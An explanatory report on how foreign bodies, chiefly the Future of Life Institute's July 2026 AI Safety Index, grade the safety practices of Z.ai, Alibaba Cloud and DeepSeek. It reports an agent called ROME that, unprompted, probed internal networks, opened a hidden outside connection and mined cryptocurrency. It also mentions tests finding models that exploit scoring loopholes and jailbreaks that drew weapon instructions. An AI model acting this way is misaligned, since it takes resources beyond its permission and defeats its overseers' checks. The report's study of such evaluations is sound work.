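# Foreign organizations as the main outside assessors of Chinese AI developers' safety practices

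## What an outside assessment of a developer's safety practices is

An outside assessment of an artificial intelligence (AI) developer is a judgement of the company or its products by a body that the company neither owns nor controls. Some assessors examine the models, while others examine the company's safety practices, meaning what it does to find and reduce the risks of its models through testing, written policies, incident response, staffing and disclosure. The best-known assessment of practices is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit that convenes a panel of experts twice a year to grade AI companies from A to F. The July 2026 edition covers nine companies, three of them Chinese: Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek.

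Foreign interest in these companies has a practical reason, which is that US or Chinese developers make the vast majority of models that could power an agent able to carry out a cyber break-in on its own, according to *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* in The Indian Express. Organisations outside China seem to produce much of what the public can read about how each Chinese developer manages such risks, though this depends on which assessments one counts.

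DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, grew out of a hedge fund and drew worldwide attention in January 2025 with R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before answering. Z.ai, in Beijing, develops the GLM models and was called Zhipu AI until mid-2025. Alibaba Cloud, the computing arm of the e-commerce group Alibaba, develops the Qwen models. The other large developers are Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models; MiniMax; ByteDance, which created TikTok; Tencent, which runs the messaging service WeChat; and Baidu, best known for its search engine. Of these eight companies, only DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have grades in the July 2026 index, so statements about how "Chinese developers" score there apply only to those three.

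### Four kinds of assessment

Readers easily confuse a practice rating, a model test, a regulator's approval and a company's report on itself.

A practice rating grades how a company works. Assessors read its policies and technical papers, send it questions and score what they find against a list of criteria. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's panel gave DeepSeek an F overall. The first recommendation to the company was to publish a safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if a model has them. Part of each overall grade in the institute's index, however, reflects how the models behave, because one of the six domains includes their scores on safety benchmarks.

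A model test measures the behaviour of a released model, not the company's practices. The US start-up Gray Swan, for instance, measured how often models exploit a loophole to score well without doing the task. iAfrica reported in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that open models from Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst. Anyone could repeat that test without knowing whether Z.ai has an incident team. In *Toward a safer future* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis introduced a "Safety Index" that measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It is also a model test, although its name resembles that of the index that grades companies.

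A regulator's approval gives a company permission to operate. Chinese regulators require a filing, which combines registration with a security assessment, before a company offers a generative AI service to the public in China. Baidu opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to the general public in August 2023 after regulators approved it. The regulators' decision binds the company, unlike a foreign grade, but it doesn't measure how well the company manages risk. The Indian Express reported that SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, reads Beijing's binding rules as mainly governing applications and their effects on users, with no requirement to conduct or publish risk assessments based on a model's capabilities. Regulation still affects ratings of safety practices. According to Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*, reviewers for the December 2025 edition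 of the index judged that binding rules on content labelling and incident reporting gave Chinese firms stronger baseline accountability than Western ones on some indicators, although none of the three Chinese firms had a public safety framework.

The last kind is the company's own account. DeepSeek says in a public document on how it trains its models that it runs safety evaluations and adversarial tests and develops internal systems for managing risk. The Arabic-language outlet Arab 48 pointed out in *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) that such a description differs from a test result that readers can tie to a particular release. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, has complained that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", in a talk that Stanford HAI summarised in *Strengthening AI Accountability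 Through Better Third Party Evaluations*. Self-reports can still include unfavourable results. Lingua Sinica noted in *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* that DeepSeek's technical papers give a figure for jailbreaks (successful attempts to get a model past its safeguards) up to three times higher than for equivalent models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI.

### Who counts as outside

The simplest test of whether an assessor is outside a developer is whether the developer owns it. A company's own safety team is not an outside assessor, however candid it is. But a developer can also influence an assessor it does not own by choosing the method, paying the assessor, or deciding what the assessor may publish.

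Whoever picks the tests can influence the result. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's AI testing body, says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that one advantage of third-party testers is that they have no conflicts of interest when choosing which risks to examine. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) similarly says that auditors should set their own criteria instead of confirming an approach that the company selected.

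Some developers pay outside assessors that they do not own. In a Future of Life Institute survey, OpenAI named six outside testers with which it had no governance ties, but it listed only three of them as having no financial ties: UK AISI, the research nonprofit METR, and the US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Google DeepMind answered that it pays for evaluations and that the payments do not depend on the conclusions. OpenAI said that testers may publish freely on work they do with a released model but need its approval to publish findings from before the release. It also has final say over its system cards, the safety documents that accompany its releases.

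An assessment is outside only if the developer neither owns nor controls the assessor. It still counts as outside if the developer pays for it, suggests the method or reviews the text, but readers then have reason to discount it. The index does well by this standard. The Institute picks the indicators itself, chose panel members partly because they had no conflicts of interest, and graded Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek although neither answered its survey. Gray Swan is a more mixed case because it develops benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it tests, though it says that it funds its public evaluations independently and controls the findings. iAfrica reported that an Nvidia model was the most vulnerable of all to malicious instructions hidden in the content it processed, at 94.3%, so that result at least shows no sign of leniency.

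### Who counts as foreign

An assessor is foreign to a Chinese developer if its headquarters, funders and judges are outside China. Usually all three are either inside or outside the country. When they are split, the best guide is where the organisation that sets the criteria and publishes the result under its name is based, because that organisation chooses the questions and decides whether to publish.

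The Future of Life Institute's index is a foreign assessment with a Chinese participant. The institute issues its announcements from Campbell, California, as in Cumming (2025), *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, and most of its reviewers work in North America or Britain. The exception is Yi Zeng, a professor at Renmin University of China and the founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. The American organisers chose the companies and the indicators, gathered the evidence and averaged his grades with those of the other reviewers.

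Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy with an office abroad, poses the opposite problem. One of its staff, Kwan Yee Ng, is listed as a contributor to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Despite its foreign office and international work, Concordia is still based in Beijing, so a rating of Chinese companies under its own name would be domestic. Foreign funding for such a rating would make that classification less clear, but foreign control over the criteria would do so more.

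A state laboratory, such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory, is a domestic outside assessor when it tests a private company's model, because the company does not own it. If state funding disqualified it, CAISI and UK AISI would be disqualified too. However, if a regulator orders the test as part of a filing, the test is part of the approval process rather than a separate assessment. Brundage and colleagues call for auditors to be free from political as well as commercial influence, and it is fair to ask whether government testers in any country meet that standard.

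A foreign journal's referees are harder to classify. Those who reviewed DeepSeek's R1 paper for the British journal *Nature* were clearly outsiders, but they judged a manuscript that DeepSeek had chosen to submit, and their approval covers the claims in it. They did not review how the company handles incidents or who may stop a release. Such peer review is a useful check on a company's report about itself, but it is not a practice rating.

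### The claim and what it rests on

In these terms, the testable claim is that foreign bodies produce most of the published assessments in which a body other than the company or its regulator judges a named Chinese developer's practices.

Foreign organizations that publish such assessments include the index's publisher and SemiAnalysis, whose assessment covers only disclosure. SemiAnalysis researchers reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, and found a published safety result that they could match to the specific model for 31 of them. Arab 48 reported that the firm warned against using the companies' percentages to rank their safety, because companies differ in how they name versions and sizes.

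It is harder to show that Chinese bodies seldom do the same, because an absence is hard to prove and anyone who searches mainly in English will miss things. In October 2026 Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, released the results of 34 evaluations of a DeepSeek model, which it had run without funding, free computing or special access from DeepSeek. AsiaOne, in *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), called the report an "unusual public assessment by a Chinese group", which is some evidence that such assessments are rare. Fangcun is a Chinese outside assessor that named the developer, so its report disproves the broader claim that only foreigners test Chinese models in public. The report does not disprove the narrower claim that Chinese bodies seldom assess developers' safety practices, because Fangcun tested a model and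 did not rate how DeepSeek works.

The institutional evidence supports the same conclusion, though less directly. In February 2025, China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, a self-described counterpart to the foreign AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that the association served mainly to represent China in international discussions and did not appear set up to test frontier models independently. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists ten members in its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), including the United States, the European Union, Singapore and Kenya, but not China. Both facts concern government bodies and model testing, and a university or consultancy could rate companies without government involvement or model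 tests.

Whether most outside assessment is foreign also depends on whether one counts assessors or publications. The Future of Life Institute has published four editions of its index, and counting each separately could let one organisation decide the result. Counting assessors is fairer. By that count, a single Chinese body that began to publish grades for named companies would weaken the claim that most are foreign, and a handful could overturn it.

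Because the definition excludes the regulator, which has the most power to inspect a Chinese company, a critic may object that the answer is decided in advance. The objection is sound against anyone who infers that nobody in China checks these developers. It is weaker against the claim as stated, which concerns what the public can read about a given company's conduct. Readers can learn from an approval that a service may operate, but little about how the developer decides that a model is safe enough to release.

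### What outsiders can see without permission

DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai produce open models that users can download and modify, as NDTV noted in *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. A model is open-weight if anyone may download its parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. Once a tester abroad has the files on a local machine, the developer cannot refuse access, limit the number of queries or see what the tester asks.

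The developer of a proprietary model decides how much access outsiders get, and many providers hesitate to grant deep access, according to *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025). The Future of Life Institute's survey distinguishes five levels of access, from lowest to highest: the ordinary interface with its filters on, the same interface with filters off, a version of the model without harmlessness training, the ability to retrain the model, and direct access to its weights and internal activations. Google DeepMind reported that it had switched filters off for its pre-release testers, and OpenAI reported that it had given its pre-release testers a version without harmlessness training. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets direct access to its weights.

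Outsiders have this freedom only once a model is released. External pre-deployment testing still requires an invitation, and Z.ai told the Institute that it had commissioned none for its most capable public model. A downloaded model may also differ from the service that most people use. DeepSeek says that a "risk control system" deals with the jailbreaks its papers report, so testing the downloaded model alone may overstate what an ordinary website user could extract. Lingua Sinica tried the website, however, and still obtained instructions for making anthrax and napalm. Fangcun instead used DeepSeek's public API.

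Outsiders rely on a company's published documents and its answers to questions to learn whether its staff checked a model for help with biological weapons, or who has the authority to halt a launch. Downloading the model does not reveal these things. Z.ai answered the Institute's survey in 2026 and said its Safety Center had "10+" technical staff. Readers abroad cannot verify that figure, and the Institute concedes that it has to take companies' official reports as truthful. Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek did not answer the survey, so the panel had only public material on them.

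Brundage and colleagues observe that most third-party assessments today rely on public information and publicly accessible products, in the West as well as elsewhere. They propose audits in which outsiders would see internal records and interview staff under confidentiality terms. They argue for examining whole organisations partly because a model can cause harm even if the company only uses it internally, and outsiders cannot download such a model.

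## How the AI Safety Index grades Chinese developers

The Future of Life Institute published the fourth edition of its index, Summer 2026, in July 2026. It is the latest edition, and the institute's home page still listed it among recent projects in early December 2026. The report is at least 120 pages long. Most of those pages contain the evidence tables given to the reviewers, so readers can see much of the evidence behind a grade.

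### From nine companies to nine grades

The institute chooses companies for the index mainly by the strength of their models. It used the 11 April 2026 rankings on Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models. It also considered whether each company was still investing in the most advanced systems, and made sure that North America, Europe and Asia each had at least one company. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten on that date, but the institute kept it for one more edition because of its sustained investment in research toward superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. DeepSeek then released V4, and the reviewers assessed that model. DeepSeek may not appear in later editions, and a Chinese developer could leave the index for reasons unrelated to its safety practices.

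The reviewers grade each company in six domains, which together contain 37 indicators. Each indicator is a topic on which the institute collects facts, such as whether a company pays outsiders who find ways around its safeguards.

- Risk Assessment (six indicators) covers the tests that a company ran on its current flagship model.
- Current Harms (nine) covers scores on public safety benchmarks, along with watermarking, privacy, past incidents and military use.
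- Safety Frameworks (four) covers the company's published policy on dangerous capabilities.
- Existential Safety (four) covers plans and research for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities.
- Governance and Accountability (four) covers legal structure and the protection of whistleblowers.
- Information Sharing (ten) covers what the company discloses, which voluntary schemes it has joined and how it engages with lawmakers.

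The institute's staff gathered evidence from system cards, research papers, company policies, interviews, testimony and press reports. On 20 April 2026 they emailed each company a survey of 35 questions on matters that companies seldom publish. Five of the nine replied. The staff stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so anything a company published later will count only in a later edition. That day the institute sent the panel its grading sheets, which set out the evidence for each company under each indicator and summarise the relevant Chinese rules for each domain.

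Seven reviewers graded this evidence, though not all of them graded every domain. They gave each company a letter grade in each domain, guided by a written scale. In Risk Assessment, for example, an F means no credible assessment and a D means fragmented assessments without external review. The standards are absolute, so all nine companies could fail. The indicators within a domain have no fixed weights, so each reviewer decides which matter most.

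The institute converts letter grades to numbers on the US grade-point scale, where an A is 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F zero. A plus adds 0.3 and a minus subtracts 0.3. A company's score in each domain is the average of the reviewers' grades, and its overall score is the average of its six domain scores. Each domain therefore counts for a sixth of the result, so the four indicators of Existential Safety together carry as much weight as the ten of Information Sharing. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can see the average but not how much the reviewers disagreed.

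### The July 2026 results

The scorecard that the Future of Life Institute issued with the report gives these grades for the three Chinese companies, the top scorer and the two other companies that failed:

| Domain | Anthropic | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | xAI | DeepSeek | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | C+ | F | F | D- | F | F |
| Current Harms | B- | C- | C- | F | D- | F |
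| Safety Frameworks | B- | D- | D- | D | F | F |
| Existential Safety | D+ | F | F | F | F | F |
| Governance and Accountability | B | F | D- | F | F | F |
| Information Sharing | B+ | D | D | D | D- | D- |
| **Overall grade** | C+ | D- | D- | F | F | F |
| **Overall score** | 2.66 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.33 |

Z.ai came fifth of the nine, Alibaba Cloud sixth and DeepSeek eighth. The failing companies were xAI (American), DeepSeek (Chinese) and Mistral (European), and the institute concluded that inadequate safety is a global rather than regional problem. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) likewise opened by reporting that the world's largest AI companies were weakening their commitments, and listed the same three companies as failing. The institute's conclusion fits the bottom of the table better than the top. The four companies that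 scored above Z.ai (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) are all American or American-owned, and Z.ai scored less than half of third-placed Google DeepMind's 2.01.

### Why Z.ai ranks above Alibaba Cloud

The table appears to contain a mistake. Z.ai has a higher score than Alibaba Cloud, but Alibaba Cloud has the better letter grade in Governance and Accountability, and the two have the same grades in the other five domains.

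Converting the published letters to points makes the puzzle plain:

- Z.ai: (0 + 1.7 + 0.7 + 0 + 0 + 1.0) ÷ 6 = 0.57
- Alibaba Cloud: (0 + 1.7 + 0.7 + 0 + 0.7 + 1.0) ÷ 6 = 0.68

Both results are well below the published scores of 0.88 and 0.87, and they put the companies in the opposite order. The reason is that the institute averages the domain scores themselves, and each letter stands for a range of scores. The overall scores and letters in the last two scorecards all fit one rule: a company gets the highest letter whose value its average reaches. An average of 0.70 is a D-, while 0.69 is an F. (The running text of the 2026 report gives OpenAI a C+ for 2.28, but the scorecard has a C, as the rule requires.)

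If domain letters follow the same rule, an F covers every average below 0.7. Suppose five reviewers give a company D, D, D-, F and F. The average is 0.54, so the published letter would be an F even though three of the five gave a passing grade.

Z.ai's six domain scores must therefore add up to about 5.28, which is six times its average of 0.88. The C-, the D- and the D can account for between 3.4 and 4.3 of those points, which leaves an average of between 0.3 and 0.6 for each of the three Fs. Some reviewers must therefore have given Z.ai better than an F in those domains. The same calculation for DeepSeek gives an average of between 0.2 and 0.4 for its four Fs, so they were probably lower than Z.ai's, a difference the letter grades don't show.

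Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are practically tied. Their overall scores differ by 0.01, and in a domain with five graders, one reviewer giving a company a D instead of a D- would change its overall score by that much. Z.ai's lead of 0.41 over DeepSeek is more meaningful. With five graders in every domain, closing it would require the reviewers' grades to change by more than one step on average.

Both companies' passing grades also depend on a single domain, Current Harms. Without it, Z.ai would average between 0.65 and 0.72 over the other five domains and Alibaba Cloud between 0.64 and 0.71, both near the line between a D- and an F. xAI would average between 0.63 and 0.79, so their lead over it could disappear. The other five domains depend mostly on what companies write down, and the Chinese companies do worst in them.

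### What the evidence sheets held

The Risk Assessment sheet gives the reasons for the three Fs in that domain. The Future of Life Institute checked the documents on DeepSeek's V4, Z.ai's GLM-5 and Alibaba Cloud's Qwen 3.5 Max for dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help with serious harm. It sorted these evaluations into five areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, the automation of AI research, misalignment (a model pursuing aims that its developer did not intend) and manipulation. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud are marked "Not Mentioned" in all five.

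Z.ai has the same entry in three areas and little more in the others. On biological and chemical weapons, the institute recorded that Z.ai released the same model version it had evaluated but gave no details of the evaluation. On cyberattacks, the institute recorded that GLM-5 scored 43.2% on CyberGym, a public benchmark that tests whether an AI system can find vulnerabilities in real open-source software. The institute added that this score was not related to risk assessment.

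That remark reflects how Z.ai used CyberGym, which the same row also lists among Anthropic's evaluations. Anthropic used the test, along with other exercises and outside testing by UK AISI, to judge whether the cyber abilities of its Claude Opus 4.7 model had raised the level of risk. Z.ai reported a score in a technical paper, and the institute found no sign that anyone had used it to draw a conclusion about danger. A safety team should treat a high CyberGym score as a warning, even if customers may see it as a selling point. The institute's distinction is reasonable for a domain that grades companies, although outsiders can still learn something from the score about what GLM-5 can do.

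The institute found almost as little evidence on the remaining indicators. It found no description from any of the three companies of how they drew out a model's full abilities during testing, no public programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws, and no external testing before release. None of the nine companies in the index had commissioned an independent review of its safety evaluations or run a controlled trial of whether the model assessed makes people better at causing harm. The Chinese companies fell behind on the other indicators, where the leading American companies had something to show.

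A company can do little and still avoid an F here. xAI got a D- with a short set of benchmark results on biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and deception, even though reviewers complained of "gaping holes".

#### Benchmarks, incidents and open weights

The Current Harms sheet is much fuller, because others had already tested the models. It includes four sets of benchmark results:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM 5.1 | Qwen 3.6 Max (preview) | Claude Opus 4.7 | Mistral Large |
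|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety (higher is better, maximum 1) | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| AIR-Bench (higher is better, maximum 1) | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| TrustLLM (higher is better, maximum 1) | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Center for AI Safety dashboard (lower is better) | 60.2 | 54.5 | 56.3 | 34.8 | 69.3 |

HELM Safety, from Stanford University, combines five tests on topics such as social bias and resistance to jailbreaks. AIR-Bench measures how often a model refuses requests it should refuse, across 314 risk categories. TrustLLM covers truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and ethics. The dashboard of the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, averages six tests, including whether a model lies under pressure and whether outsiders can get an AI agent to violate its instructions.

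Alibaba Cloud's model had the best HELM Safety result of the eight listed in the sheet, and Z.ai's had the best AIR-Bench result. Meta's model had no scores. The Chinese models did worse on the dashboard. On its test of refusing hazardous virology questions, where lower is again better, DeepSeek's model scored 100, Alibaba Cloud's 99.5 and Z.ai's 98.4, against 42.3 for Claude Opus 4.7. However, Google's Gemini did no better than Alibaba Cloud's model. The dashboard had no result for Alibaba Cloud's model on attacks against AI agents, so that model's average covers five tests instead of six.

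Average scores can hide weak results on individual tests. GLM 5.1 scored 0.46 on the part of HELM Safety that checks whether a model balances helpfulness with caution. DeepSeek's model scored 0.68 on resistance to jailbreaks, compared with 0.99 for Alibaba Cloud's.

Benchmarks alone cannot explain the grades in this domain. xAI's model matched Google's on HELM Safety, AIR-Bench and TrustLLM and beat it on the dashboard, yet Google DeepMind got a C and xAI an F. Reviewers marked xAI down because its Grok chatbot had produced sexualised images of real people, including minors. Public incidents probably influenced the Chinese grades too, and each of the three companies has at least one on its sheet:

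- **DeepSeek** left a database open to anyone on the internet, with more than a million records that included users' chats. Researchers at the security firm Wiz found it. DeepSeek never replied to them, but it closed the database within about half an hour of their first contact.
- **Z.ai** appeared on a public list from China's National Cyber Security Information Centre, because its Qingyan chatbot collected more information than users had authorised.
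- **Alibaba Cloud** had an experimental agent called ROME that, without any instruction, probed internal networks during training, opened a hidden connection to an outside address and diverted computing power to mining cryptocurrency. The company's firewall caught it, and Alibaba's researchers described the episode in a paper. Reviewers gave the company credit for having dealt with it properly.

ROME is the most alarming of the three incidents in terms of AI risk, but it may have hurt Alibaba Cloud's standing with the panel the least. Credit for disclosure matters because a company that said nothing about such an incident would have no entry on the sheet.

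Open weights count for and against a developer in this domain. The institute recorded that nothing in the files of DeepSeek's and Z.ai's flagship models prevents users from training the safeguards away. Open weights are an advantage for user privacy because people can run the model on their own machines. Alibaba Cloud keeps its flagship closed and releases smaller Qwen models, so it has the opposite entries. All three Chinese companies have a "Yes" for watermarking because a 2025 national standard requires labels on AI-generated content. The institute describes this legal duty and says the government enforces it, but reports no results from checking the companies' output.

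This edition adds military use as a topic. The sheet records US government allegations that all three companies have helped the Chinese military. Z.ai and Alibaba deny the allegations, and DeepSeek has not commented. The institute says reviewers explicitly weighed military work only in Anthropic's case.

One entry in this sheet looks misplaced. Under Alibaba Cloud's incidents, the institute printed survey answers about emergency drills and the ability to withdraw a model within 12 hours, but it lists Alibaba Cloud among the companies that did not reply. The answers may belong to Z.ai, which did reply and whose incident-response arrangements the reviewers praised. If so, a reviewer who relied on the sheet could have credited the wrong company. The two companies' scores differ by 0.01, so one such mistake could have determined which ranked higher.

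#### Frameworks, governance and disclosure

None of the three Chinese companies had its own safety framework, so the institute instead gave reviewers a set of AI safety commitments that all three had signed. The commitments came from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry. One asks companies to strengthen their assessment of how people might abuse AI in frontier fields. A reviewer dismissed such pledges as "generic and used only as a reference". Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud still got a D- because reviewers gave them some credit for their dedicated safety teams. DeepSeek got an F, and xAI, which had published a framework with serious gaps, got a D.

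Given those letter grades, a thin framework would do little for a company's overall grade. If DeepSeek published one that earned xAI's D and nothing else changed, its overall score would rise from 0.47 to between 0.52 and 0.69, which is still an F. A framework as good as Anthropic's would raise it to a D-. In practice, a serious framework would probably help in other domains too, because a company that follows one has to run tests and say who may stop a release.

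In Governance and Accountability, some reviewers found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek and Z.ai, while others pointed out that nobody had reported a case of retaliation at either company. Alibaba Cloud has a documented case of retaliation against an employee who reported a sexual assault, yet it finished above both with a D-, so the panel evidently gave little credit for having no reported retaliation.

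In Information Sharing, none of the three Chinese companies publishes its system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) or a description of how the model should behave. Google DeepMind and Meta don't publish either one, though Google DeepMind still got a B-. All three Chinese companies failed Existential Safety, as did Meta, xAI and Mistral, because reviewers saw little engagement with the subject or no credible strategy.

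### Praise and "complete passivity"

The Future of Life Institute condensed the reviewers' comments into a list of strengths and recommendations for each company. Z.ai's listed strengths are greater transparency than its Chinese peers, some safety research that it has built into its products, and plans for responding to incidents and limiting threats from models its own staff use. The reviewers praised Alibaba Cloud for better benchmark results than they had expected, for being more open than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave, and for dividing safety work between the Qwen team, which looks after the models, and Alibaba's security team. The institute listed no strengths for DeepSeek, xAI or Mistral.

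The institute gave all three Chinese companies the same three recommendations, word for word: to publish a full safety framework and governance structure, to set up and publicise a whistleblower policy, and to move from "passive deference to regulation" to proactive safety research. It added that each company's rating largely reflected the Chinese regulatory environment rather than leadership by the company itself.

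The institute's harshest phrase appears in its advice on research, where it wrote that leaving everything to government guidance amounts to "complete passivity" as a strategy for the existential risks of highly advanced AI. This charge is narrower than the phrase suggests when quoted alone, because it concerns systems that could escape human control. It could apply even to a company that filters harmful answers, labels content and runs an incident team.

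Even so, the same advice does not suit all three companies equally well. The reviewers praised Z.ai for proactive safety research but also advised it to move toward such research. These statements are consistent if the praise refers to ordinary product safety and the advice to extreme risks, but the report does not make that distinction. The request for a framework is much clearer. It applies equally to all three companies, and outsiders can check whether a company has met it.

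### The grades since December 2024

The first edition of the index, in December 2024, included one Chinese company, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), which got a D. In July 2025 Zhipu AI fell to an F, and DeepSeek entered with an F. Alibaba Cloud joined in the third edition, which Cumming announced on 2 December 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute, Z.ai got a D (1.12) in that edition, DeepSeek a D (1.02) and Alibaba Cloud a D- (0.98).

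All three scores fell in July 2026: Z.ai's by 0.24, Alibaba Cloud's by 0.11 and DeepSeek's by 0.55. The domain grades in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) show where the losses came from:

| Domain, December 2025 → July 2026 | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | D+ → F | D → F | D → F |
| Current Harms | D → C- | D+ → C- | D+ → D- |
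| Safety Frameworks | D- → D- | F → D- | F → F |
| Existential Safety | F → F | F → F | F → F |
| Governance and Accountability | D → F | D+ → D- | D → F |
| Information Sharing | C- → D | D+ → D | C- → D- |

Over the four editions, Z.ai's grade has gone from D to F to D to D-, and DeepSeek's from F to D and back to F within a year. Companies' safety practices seldom improve and worsen that quickly, so some of the change in grades probably comes from the index itself.

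The institute says it keeps its indicators largely stable so that readers can follow each company over time, and 35 of the 37 indicators carried over from December 2025. The two new indicators, on major incidents and military use, are both in Current Harms, the only domain in which Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both improved. The models also changed between editions, because the reviewers assess each company's current flagship. Even within the 2026 edition, the Risk Assessment sheet covers GLM-5 and Qwen 3.5 Max, while the benchmark results are for GLM 5.1 and a preview of Qwen 3.6 Max.

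Scores can also drift because of the review panel. Most members stayed the same, but Robert Trager of Oxford University joined in 2026. Because the indicators have no fixed weights, even a returning reviewer may emphasize different ones from one edition to the next. In a domain with five graders, a newcomer who grades one letter below the average of the other four lowers the domain score by 0.2. If that happened in all six domains, a company's overall score would drop by 0.2 without any change in its practices. That is nearly as large as Z.ai's drop and larger than Alibaba Cloud's.

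The panel may have graded Risk Assessment more strictly, since Anthropic and OpenAI both fell from B to C+ in that category, which may partly explain why the Chinese companies fell to F. But stricter grading overall is unlikely to explain a drop as large as DeepSeek's, because Anthropic's overall score barely changed, from 2.67 to 2.66, and Meta's rose from 1.10 to 1.32.

DeepSeek's grades fell in four domains. Two of the declines have plausible causes in the evidence. The sheets record no dangerous-capability evaluations for V4, and reviewers found its benchmark results poor compared with those of most other companies. The fall from D to F in Governance and Accountability is harder to attribute to the company. The panel had almost no information about DeepSeek in that domain and disagreed about how to interpret its absence, so the grade could have fallen because reviewers judged missing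 information more harshly, even if DeepSeek had changed nothing.

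## Other ratings of company disclosure and safety policies

DeepSeek's governance grade depended partly on how reviewers interpreted missing information. Other foreign assessors have set rules for such gaps. Under Stanford's transparency index, a company gets no point for anything it leaves undisclosed. SaferAI, a nonprofit that scores safety frameworks, leaves out companies that have not published one. This rule excludes all three Chinese companies in the AI Safety Index because none has a framework to score.

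### Stanford's transparency index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much AI developers tell the public about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run. Researchers at Stanford and other American universities started it in 2023 and first included Chinese companies in the latest edition, published in December 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives companies one point for each of 100 indicators they satisfy. Thirty-four indicators cover what goes into a model, such as training data, computing power and the pay of data workers. Thirty cover the model itself, including its capabilities, its risks and how the company released it. The other 36 cover what happens after release, from who uses the model to how the company enforces its rules on use.

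Only ten indicators come under the headings of risks and mitigations. One covers whether the developer tested the model's risks before release and published the results, and another covers which outsiders tested it. Some indicators under other headings, such as those on risk thresholds and whistleblower protection, also overlap with the AI Safety Index. But a company can just as easily lose points for not disclosing its water consumption or what it pays for licensed data. A low total therefore shows that a company discloses little, but not whether the gaps concern safety.

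The researchers asked 23 companies to report on their own practices, and seven did. For six others, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, the researchers prepared reports from public information. They collected this information by hand, then used an AI agent to look for anything they had missed and reviewed each item it found. The remaining ten companies sent no report and have no score.

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the website of a project at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, gives DeepSeek a score of 32 out of 100 and Alibaba 26. The average for all 13 companies was 41, but it was raised by three that sell mainly to other businesses, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which averaged 78. The other ten averaged about 30, so DeepSeek was slightly above the average for that group and Alibaba slightly below it. Meta scored 31, Mistral 18 and xAI 14.

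The two Chinese companies probably lost some points by not sending a report. In the 2024 edition, companies used their reports to publish new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. A gain of that size would have lifted both DeepSeek and Alibaba above the 2025 average, although the researchers have since made several indicators stricter. Anthropic's result suggests that the missing reports explain only part of the two companies' below-average scores, since a company that already publishes a lot can score well without one. Anthropic did not send a report either, yet it outscored Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta, which all did.

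Developers of open models scored higher on average, but whether a company releases its weights is only one of the 100 indicators. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta, three of the most influential open developers, averaged only 30.

The scores are also becoming outdated, because Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) covers DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen 3, and both companies have since released newer flagship models. DeepSeek scores higher than Alibaba here but lower in the July 2026 AI Safety Index. These results are compatible because the two indexes cover different models and largely different questions.

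### What Zhipu promised at Seoul

On 21 May 2024, the first day of the AI Seoul Summit, Britain and South Korea announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Zhipu AI, now Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among them. The UK government said the signatories had promised that, in extreme cases, they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks.

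In the voluntary commitments made at the AI Seoul Summit, each signatory promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next AI summit, in France, according to the text in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Outsiders could check whether signatories kept this promise. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reported that the signatories also agreed to assess risks throughout a model's life, set thresholds for unacceptable risk and explain how they would keep their models below those thresholds.

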